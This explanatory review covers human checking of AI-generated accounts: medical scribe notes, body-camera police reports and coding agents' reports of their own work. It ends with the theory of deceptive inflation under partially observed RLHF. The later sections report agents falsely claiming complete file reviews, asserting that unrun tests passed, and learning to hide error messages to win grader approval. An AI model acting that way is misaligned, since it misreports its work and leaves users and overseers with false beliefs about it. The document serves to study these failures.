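The second method puts the same idea into a single prompt, written by the automatic optimiser, which tells the model to list the facts and then check them. It worked only when the model could reason at length. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. It costs 4.6 cents a note, about a tenth of the 45 cents for the four-step procedure. But it returns only a score, so the clinician still has to find what is missing, whereas the four-step procedure names the missing fact.

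If 180 of 1,000 notes have an omission, then at these rates the four-step procedure would flag 44 of them along with 22 complete notes, and the single prompt would flag 66 along with 51 complete notes. Each method would miss more than 110 incomplete notes. Both do better on omissions that the researchers graded critical: the four-step procedure finds 39.7% of them and the single prompt finds 58.9%.

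In a further experiment, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge a finished list of facts but still asked for one overall score. Its average on paired notes rose from 0.570 to 0.634. When the judge instead gave a separate verdict on each fact, the average reached 0.786, so most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts rather than the list itself.

How the software combines those verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. On average, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. These figures are close because one missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes an average. In a test on 131 notes with omissions, a cut-off based on this average caught 7.6% of them. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms.

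Both methods failed almost completely when the note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only the main statement. The four-step procedure flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. The fact still appeared in these notes, but usually under a different heading, so a colleague who looked only at the list of examinations, for example, would miss it.

The measured rates also do not hold for real scribe notes. Among audit notes in which the strict reviewers had upheld no error, the two methods flagged 22.4% and 44.2%. Some of the flagged notes may have contained real omissions that the strict reviewers had rejected. With a new cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with an upheld omission and 5.2% of the others.

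A list made from the transcript cannot include anything the microphone missed. It also does little to catch invented statements, because a note can contain every listed fact and a false one as well. A hospital would need a separate check for those.

### Clinicians reviewing notes of their own visits

Clinicians can remember things that are not in the transcript. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts, typically about four hours after the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real but inaccurate or misattributed information in 9.3%.

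They judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another said a patient had diabetes. A colleague who knew neither patient might find both statements plausible.

The survey asked physicians whether the draft left out anything they would have included in their own note. The treating physician is best placed to answer, but the answer depends on personal habits as well as on the visit, so a physician who likes short notes will report fewer omissions.

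Palm and colleagues had outside specialists compare two notes for each of 97 recorded visits, one written by Suki's AI scribe and the other by a physician who had not attended the visit and worked from the same recording. The specialists had the audio and transcript but did not know who or what had written each note. They found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

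The 31% figure is well above the 11.5% that physicians reported in the Davis pilot, but this does not prove that outsiders with a recording catch more errors, because the two studies covered different visits and asked different questions. If an AI scribe adds that a doctor listened to the patient's lungs, and the doctor did so in silence, an outsider will count the statement as an invention, while the doctor would accept it as true. But a busy doctor may also skim a note about a familiar visit and miss an invention that someone with the transcript would find. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same notes to both the treating clinician and outsiders.

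Reviewers in Palm and colleagues' study preferred the AI notes overall, by 47% to 39%, even though they found more invented details in them. They rated the AI notes as more thorough and better organised, but less accurate and less concise. Everyone who wrote the study had ties to Suki.

### What reviewers change and what they miss

Editing data are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor reported that physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes untouched and typically changed about 9% of the words. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. An untouched note may have been correct, since physicians found no fault with 68% of the drafts they rated. Physicians may also have edited some notes heavily only to change the style.

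Voluntary complaints are even less informative, because clinicians may not report the errors they correct and cannot report the ones they miss. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that clinicians at a large American hospital system submitted through a scribe's app. The clinicians commented on only 467 of 50,123 visits. One user submitted 151 comments, while 415 of the 470 physicians submitted none. Medication mistakes were the largest group of safety-related comments, at 18.5%. The comments do show that clinicians notice serious errors.

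Some evidence suggests that human review works. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But wrongly transcribed words may be easier to spot than fluent statements that a language model has made up.

Planting errors gives a more direct measure, because the researchers know what there is to find. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Joshua Biro and colleagues of 20 primary care physicians near Baltimore and Washington. The physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, including four with planted errors. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and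 75% called them safe to use.

Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in this experiment caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. Unlike the AI judges, they had no particular difficulty with omissions, but they missed most errors of both kinds. The drafts were replies to messages, and because the experiment was a simulation, the physicians had no memory of a real visit to compare them with. The results therefore apply more directly to a clinician covering a colleague's inbox than to one signing a note after seeing the patient.

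None of these studies planted errors in notes of real visits and measured how many the treating clinicians caught. Fox and colleagues say the obvious next step is to study what clinicians catch. For now, they advise clinicians to concentrate on areas where serious errors are common, such as allergies, medication, and examinations that may not have taken place. They also recommend looking for planned actions that the note records as completed. In one consultation, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as done that day. A colleague who read this might assume someone had already looked at the result.

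### When the clinician heard the same mistake

Clinicians who were in the room are less able to catch errors if they don't speak the patient's language. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five visits as patient, clinician and interpreter, using scripts that contained 20 deliberate interpreting errors. The researchers played the recordings to two AI scribes and found 11 of the errors (55%) in one scribe's notes and 12 (60%) in the other's.

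Most of the copied errors were in translations of what patients or their parents said. One scribe copied eight of the ten errors in those translations, and the other copied all ten. Of the ten errors in translating the clinician, the first scribe copied three and the second copied two. The scribes may have relied more on the English half of the conversation, but the researchers saw only the finished notes and could not tell whether the scribes got the Spanish wrong or did not use it.

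In one scene, a parent says in Spanish that a child coughs at night and wheezes, and the interpreter leaves out the wheezing. One AI scribe also left it out, but the other recovered it from the parent's Spanish. A clinician reviewing the second note would remember hearing only about a cough and might delete the correct mention of wheezing. A Spanish speaker with only the recording could review this note better than the clinician who was there.

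In another scene, the clinician asks about black stools or bright red blood, both possible signs of bleeding. The interpreter asks only about the blood, and the patient says no. Both notes record that the patient denied having either. The clinician would remember asking about black stools and hearing "no", so checking the note from memory would confirm the false entry. Rabotin and colleagues counted such cases as copied errors. Without them, the rates fall to 45% and 55%.

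A note can also match the clinician's words and still mislead the next reader. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed a strong steroid cream and said not to use it for more than ten days, but the interpreter left out the limit. One AI scribe included the limit in its note. The researchers counted this as an error avoided, which is fair if the note is supposed to record the clinician's instructions. But the patient never heard the limit, and a colleague who reads the note will assume somebody explained it.

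The experiment was small and scripted, and it used versions of the scribes from August 2025, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The examples still show that a witness can correct an account only where they understood what happened. Here the patient and the interpreter are best placed to notice the errors, but they do not normally review the note before the clinician signs it.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

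Police software works much like a medical scribe. Draft One, a product of the body-camera maker Axon, transcribes the camera's audio and has a language model draft a report, which the officer completes and signs. The officer was at the scene, as the clinician was at the visit, but the report's other readers were not: the supervisor who approves it, the prosecutor who decides on charges and the defence lawyer who challenges them. They may be able to get the video, but watching it takes far longer than reading the report.

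The Heber City frog was easy to spot. In an Australian test in October 2026, the software made a more worrying error when it invented a prior threat. Threats are common in police reports, so a supervisor would have no reason to question one, yet an invented one could affect whether a court thinks the police acted reasonably. A reviewer who watched the video could see that it didn't support the statement, but someone could have made a threat before the recording began, so the reviewer might still have to ask the officer.

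The officer is also a less neutral reviewer than most clinicians. If an invented detail makes an arrest or a use of force look more justified, the officer has less reason to remove it and may not notice that it is wrong. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warned in 2024 that starting from a draft based on the camera's audio may shape what the officer remembers. The officer's memory and the video, which lawyers can normally compare as separate pieces of evidence, would then no longer be independent. Stanley therefore recommended that officers write down their own recollections first.

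Controlled studies of this software have looked mainly at speed and writing quality. A randomised trial by Ian Adams and colleagues, published in 2024, covered 85 officers and 755 reports in a police department's patrol division. It found that AI drafts made no significant difference to how long officers took to write a report. Axon has said that in its own blinded comparison, reports drafted with its software were at least as good as officers' own in completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. Axon did not list accuracy, and neither study measured how many false statements officers catch before they sign.

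Some prosecutors have refused to rely on the officer's review. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told local police chiefs that it would not accept reports with AI-assisted narratives. The office cited an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who signs such a report vouches for the mistake, and a defence lawyer can use it to attack the officer's credibility in court.

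Others want to know when police have used AI, partly because American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that could help it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police to say on the report that they used AI and to keep the first draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not save its drafts. A defence lawyer needs the first draft to see which sentences the officer changed, and so whether a false sentence in the signed report came from the software or the officer.

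## Can an AI agent's report of its own work be trusted?

When an AI agent carries out a task on its own, there is often no human witness, unlike at a medical visit or an arrest, and the agent writes the account of its own work. But the software usually keeps a detailed log of the run, so the user can check the account against a record that most readers of a medical note lack. In 2026, several research teams compared agents' accounts with these logs.

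### What a long task leaves behind

Suppose a developer asks an agent to check a payment program before its release. The agent picks an action, such as listing the files, opening one or running a test. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, which the agent reads before picking the next action. After dozens or hundreds of rounds, the agent writes a final message to the developer.

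The execution trace is the log of these rounds. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) write in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* that it typically contains the agent's actions, its tool calls and what the tools returned, along with timestamps and intermediate states. They add that traces are often too long and complex to inspect easily, particularly for people without technical training.

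*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes the log of an agent's tool calls from two texts the agent writes, its opening plan and its final report. Because the agent does not write the log, a reviewer can use the log to check both texts. The study covered 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. The typical session contained 59 tool calls, and the typical final report made four claims.

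Most developers seem to read the report and skip the log. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. "I don't care what it does in between," one of them said. Afterwards, many assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. There were exceptions, including one developer who read every line because colleagues' decisions relied on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked.

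Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' company, Microsoft, and most gave their agents small tasks. Skipping the log may be sensible for a small task, since the developer can review the finished code instead. Skipping it is riskier when the task is a review, because the report is then the main product, and a report of no problems looks much the same whether the agent read everything or almost nothing.

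### Claims to have read files that the agent never opened

OverclaimBench tests exactly this kind of task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents five sets of files to review:

- the code of a billing service, for a security audit (100 files)
- the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure, also for security (100 files)
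- the code of a payments service, to decide whether it was ready for release (221 files)
- a collection of mathematical proofs, to decide whether they were ready for sign-off (240 files)
- a software team's backlog, to plan its next few weeks of work (519 files)

The researchers tested eight commercial models, which ran in their makers' own agent software, and four models whose weights anyone can download. Each of the twelve attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. In their instructions, the researchers put no pressure on the agents to mislead anyone, and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review.

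The researchers used a lenient test of whether an agent had opened a file. A file counted as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls, including search results. Files read by a subagent, a second agent to which the first hands part of the work, also counted.

Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report to the user with the list of unopened files. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Each run also contained one to four planted defects, so the researchers could see what the reports had missed.

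| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not disclose it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

The explicit false claims are commission errors, and some were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 payment files but told the user it had read all of them, "not a sample". One of the 46 unopened files contained the only defect its review missed.

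An agent that doesn't mention the files it left unopened makes an error of omission. Grok-4.6 made few explicit false claims (8 in 100 runs) but failed to disclose unopened files in 54 runs. Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or made a false claim. Counting only false statements would therefore make Grok look far more reliable than Opus, although Grok's incomplete reviews misled the user more often. The share of incomplete runs that misled the user ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

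Agents can report an incomplete review properly. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line, listed the groups they came from, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A user who read this would know to check that folder next.

The lenient test probably misses some false claims. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. One agent read 57% of the lines in the proof collection and reported that it had read all 240 proofs, and the benchmark counts that review as complete.

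The judge's verdicts were stable. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each verdict eight times, all eight agreed for 91% of the incomplete runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading report made an explicit claim or only left something out. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, but the judge only had to interpret the report's wording, because a program had already worked out from the log which files the agent opened.

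The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. The researchers used only five tasks and made them long and demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. The 67.9% therefore does not estimate how often agents cut corners in general.

### What the unread files contained

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. They missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because they made the false claim. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The false claim still matters because it removes the user's reason to check what the agent didn't read.

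Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more of the defects (76.8%). Many of these runs came from the proof task, where defects were harder to spot, so the figure does not mean that honest agents are worse reviewers. Pooling all five tasks may also have affected the ratio of 1.8. An admission still leaves the user better informed, because the user then knows not to assume that the unread files are sound.

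When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off, some runs opened the file but still approved the proof. Their reports restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the model had recalled the standard argument instead of checking the one in the file. They also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. A log can show that the agent read the proof but not whether the agent checked it, so someone has to check the proof again to find out.

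### When a short report becomes a misleading one

Reports have to leave things out. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the final report mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. When they gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log, its average F1 score was 0.20 out of 1.

These figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions could not score above 7%. A sentence such as "I corrected the spelling in all twelve files" would count as covering one action and omitting eleven, though no reader would feel misled. Reports were also almost as sparse when the developer kept the agent's code as when the developer later changed it, with a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

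A better test is whether the report would leave the reader with a false belief that matters for what they do next. A developer doesn't need to know that the agent opened a file twice or ran a search that found nothing. But in one OverclaimBench run, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, since a program can compile a file without the agent seeing its contents, but the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. Most readers would assume that it had. The user had also asked how the agent scoped its review, so the missing fact was part of the answer.

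Claims about results are hard to judge from a report alone. One agent in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reported "All tests pass", but the log shows that it only searched the test files and never ran them. Another reported that it had created a numbered request to merge its changes, but the log contains no such step. The first claim could still be true, since the tests might have passed if someone had run them, but the log shows that the agent had no grounds for it.

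We don't know how common such claims are in everyday sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model compare claims with the log, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of these claims and the human coder accepted 36%, with low agreement between them (kappa = 0.185). They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall count of unsupported claims. The result is also a warning for anyone who plans to have an AI judge check agents' reports, because this one had the relevant parts of the log and still accepted too many claims.

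The researchers also found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. That would be a serious problem for the developers who treat the plan as a description of the work. However, part of the pattern follows from how the researchers measured it. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, so a closer match to the plan is possible only when the agent departs from it. The researchers also compared broad types of action, such as reading or writing, and the reports contained very few claims.

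### What users complain about

Users also post unprompted complaints about agents' false reports. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had carried out a task. They sorted the 6,623 failures this identified into 23 categories. Misrepresentation of some kind made up 17.3% of the failures, and 10.3% were reports of actions the agent had not taken. In one case, an agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had not updated one of them, which defined a function that nothing called.

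Like clinicians' complaints about AI scribes, these posts don't show how often errors occur. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often Reddit users mentioned a type of failure and how many survey participants had experienced it.

The survey participants read short descriptions of failures and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious types as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the 23 types. False reports of completed actions were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they were giving opinions about described cases, so experiments are a better guide to what people actually catch.

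### Do people notice when they check?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could follow its steps in text and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had estimated the youth price because it could not find the real one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

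Another participant read in the agent's log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, and believed it, but the cart contained only two. This log included the agent's own descriptions of its steps, so it was partly an account. A reviewer who reads a log needs to know which lines the software recorded and which the agent wrote.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between the three designs. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. However, an agent can make a mistake while following sensible steps, and a flowchart doesn't show whether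 it carried them out properly.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the checklist with links to the relevant parts of the log. Participants judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
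| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new interface, participants made two more correct judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers. The new interface also made them faster at finding errors and more confident when they missed them. With only 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

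The checklist may explain some of the confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. The participants then saw the agent's claim again in a more official-looking form.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people find faults in an agent's work when they have everything they need. They asked 36 people to complete short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks supplied with the task. Participants could read the requirements and the code, run their own tests and question the agent. The researchers had warned them that the supplied checks covered only basic functions.

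Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed the defect as when they fixed it.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked the code more than the task required, but much of this checking could not have revealed the defect. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its code, would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

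Skill seems to have mattered, since the six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, but they presumably spent some of that time on the repair. Seeing a visible failure may have briefly made them more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, though the second figure comes from only six people.

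This experiment tested flawed code, not false reports. An agent's false claim that it opened a file should be easier to check, because the log shows whether it did and the reviewer needs no programming skill. But someone has to suspect the claim first, and the log doesn't show whether the agent's conclusions are right.

### Why the reports go wrong

The agents could do all of this without intending to deceive. OverclaimBench compares what an agent wrote with what it did, so it counts an honest mistake and a deliberate lie in the same way. The effect on the user is also the same, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to fix the problem.

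One possible cause is lost context. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and may lose earlier material during a long run. This is unlikely to be the main cause for the eight commercial models in OverclaimBench, because the files for every task fit in their windows. The proofs took up 76% of the smallest window, and the security audit took up only 3.5%. Yet in one run of that audit, Claude Fable 5 left 59 of the 100 files unopened, missed all four defects, and reported that it had read the full source. A model might still lose track of which files it has opened, even when they all fit in its window.

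Subagents are another possible source of false claims. The main agent often sees only what its subagents report, so it is reviewing work it did not witness. Smyth and colleagues quote a document in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". But subagents can't explain most of the results. Opus 5 never used them in the main experiment, and it still made explicit false claims in 36 of 100 runs.

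To test the effect of subagents, the researchers ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest. With subagents, 195 of 600 reviews were incomplete, compared with 342 of 600 without them, and the agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. However, 93.8% of the incomplete reviews with subagents had a misleading report, compared with 80.7% of those without. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. Misleading reports were still less common overall with subagents, at about 31% of all runs compared with 46%, because many more reviews were complete.

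The remaining explanation is that training rewards reports that look successful. If a grader cannot tell finished work from a claim of finished work, an agent that admits to unread files may score worse than one that claims to have read them. Smyth and colleagues did not test this, but they cite OpenAI, which blamed graders of this kind for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions. OpenAI then trained a later model, GPT-5, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Rewarding a model for admitting failure on impossible tasks may not make it do so on tasks that are only long and tedious, or the graders may not be the only cause.

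## What does training reward when graders see only part of the work?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal. A program inferred a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, from their choices, and the robot practised to raise its score. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

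The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Training strengthened whatever people approved of, and they could not tell a hand holding the object from a hand in front of it, so the robot needn't have intended to trick anyone. The same method taught another simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, presumably because a video of a backflip shows everything people need to judge it.

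### What the grader's choices reveal

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let *s* be everything that happens in one run of an AI agent. The return G(*s*) is the total value the grader would assign to the run if they knew all of *s*. But the grader sees only an observation *o*, such as a log or a video, and different runs can produce the same observation.

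The grader therefore has to guess what happened. B(*s* | *o*) is the probability that the grader gives to run *s* after seeing *o*. The grader values an observation by averaging over the runs that could lie behind it:

expected return of *o* = Σₛ B(*s* | *o*) × G(*s*)

In the model, a grader comparing two observations usually picks the one with the higher expected return, and does so more reliably when the difference *d* is large. The probability of picking the better one is 1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)), where β measures how consistent the grader is. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. Given enough comparisons, a program can infer the differences in expected return from how often the grader picks each option.

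If the grader sees everything, these are differences in G, and training aims at the right target. Standard RLHF makes the same calculation when the grader sees only part of the run. It treats a choice between two logs as a choice between the two runs that produced them, so it gives run *s* the score

G_obs(*s*) = Σₜ B(*t* | *o*) × G(*t*)

where *o* is what the grader sees of run *s*, and *t* stands for each run that the grader thinks possible. Suppose that a real grasp is worth 10 points and a hand hovering in front of the object is worth nothing. If the video leaves the grader 90% sure of a grasp, the hovering hand scores 9.

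Training then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. We want the policy with the highest average G, which Lang and colleagues call J. Standard RLHF instead optimizes for J_obs, the average G_obs, which measures how good the work looks.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run has an overestimation error if it looks better than it is, and an underestimation error if it looks worse:

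overestimation error = max(0, G_obs(*s*) − G(*s*))

underestimation error = max(0, G(*s*) − G_obs(*s*))

A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are averages over its runs. Lang and colleagues use them to define two ways a trained policy can go wrong, each measured against the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs. In overjustification, it has a lower underestimation error but also a lower J, so the agent gives the grader a more accurate picture at the expense of the work. Their example is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

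The main theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its difference is larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is called overjustification.

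Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as a bound in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. If the trained policy is truly 10 points worse than the best one, the grader's errors must favour it over the best one by at least 10 points.

The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such a policy. It also assumes the grader does not know how the agent behaves. A perfect reasoner who knew the agent's policy and its environment exactly would give the right scores on average, even without reading any logs. Real graders may learn some of an agent's habits, but training keeps changing them.

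### When it pays to hide an error

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The agent earns 1 point for installing the driver and another 10 for installing CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can also discard any error messages by adding a few characters to the command. If it hides a failure this way, it loses a further *r* points, because the grader dislikes hidden errors.

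If CUDA installs successfully, the log shows it either way. But if the installation fails and the agent has hidden the error, the log mentions only the driver. The log looks the same if the agent installed the driver and stopped. Let *h* be the probability that the grader gives to a hidden failure on seeing this log. Stopping is worth 1 point and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − *r*, so the grader values the log at

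(1 − *h*) × 1 + *h* × (−4 − *r*) = 1 − *h*(5 + *r*)

An openly reported failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore raises the agent's score as long as 1 − *h*(5 + *r*) is greater than −4, which means

*h* < 5 / (5 + *r*)

If *r* is 1, hiding errors is rewarded until the grader is more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure. The threshold is 50% if *r* is 5 and 20% if *r* is 20. A grader who strongly dislikes hidden errors can discourage them with less suspicion, because even a small chance of one makes the log look bad.

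The table shows the average returns when *r* is 1, the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and the grader's suspicion *h* is 50%.

| After installing the driver | Actual return (J) | Apparent return (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the policy looks 1.5 points better than it is. If the grader's suspicion rises to 90%, the apparent return from hiding errors falls to 3.3, and RLHF selects the honest installation.

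But suspicion can do harm when the installation is likely to fail. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver, because stopping is worth 1 point and trying to install CUDA averages −2.5. A grader with 90% suspicion will probably take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so stopping appears to be worth −4.4. RLHF then selects an attempt with errors visible, a mistake called overjustification, because the error message proves that the agent isn't hiding anything. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one-third, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right policy.

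In the mirror case, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. Ordinary logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as no attempt. A verbose option records the success but also fills the log with details the grader doesn't want to read. Success earns 5 points, or 4 with the verbose option, and failure loses 1 point. The table again uses an assumed success rate of 50% and leaves out the points for Python. The trusting grader is 90% sure that a log without errors means NumPy is installed, and the sceptical grader is 10% sure.

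| After installing Python | Actual return | Apparent return, trusting grader | Apparent return, sceptical grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy, ordinary logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy, verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent learns to stop and take credit for an installation it never attempted when the grader is trusting, and to fill the log with unwanted detail when the grader is sceptical. It switches between the two when the grader is 30% sure. Ordinary logging is the best policy, but it doesn't look best at any level of trust, because stopping leaves the same clean log without the risk of a visible failure.

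When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on these two tasks, the agents switched policies where the formulas predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy task. The examples are deliberately small. In practice, a missing error message might be one line among thousands, and nobody would know exactly how suspicious the grader was.

### Evidence from language models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, the model wrote a short program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests on it. The table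 shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, people's general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points more often overall, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The evaluators had not become careless. They were paid more for correct verdicts, used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

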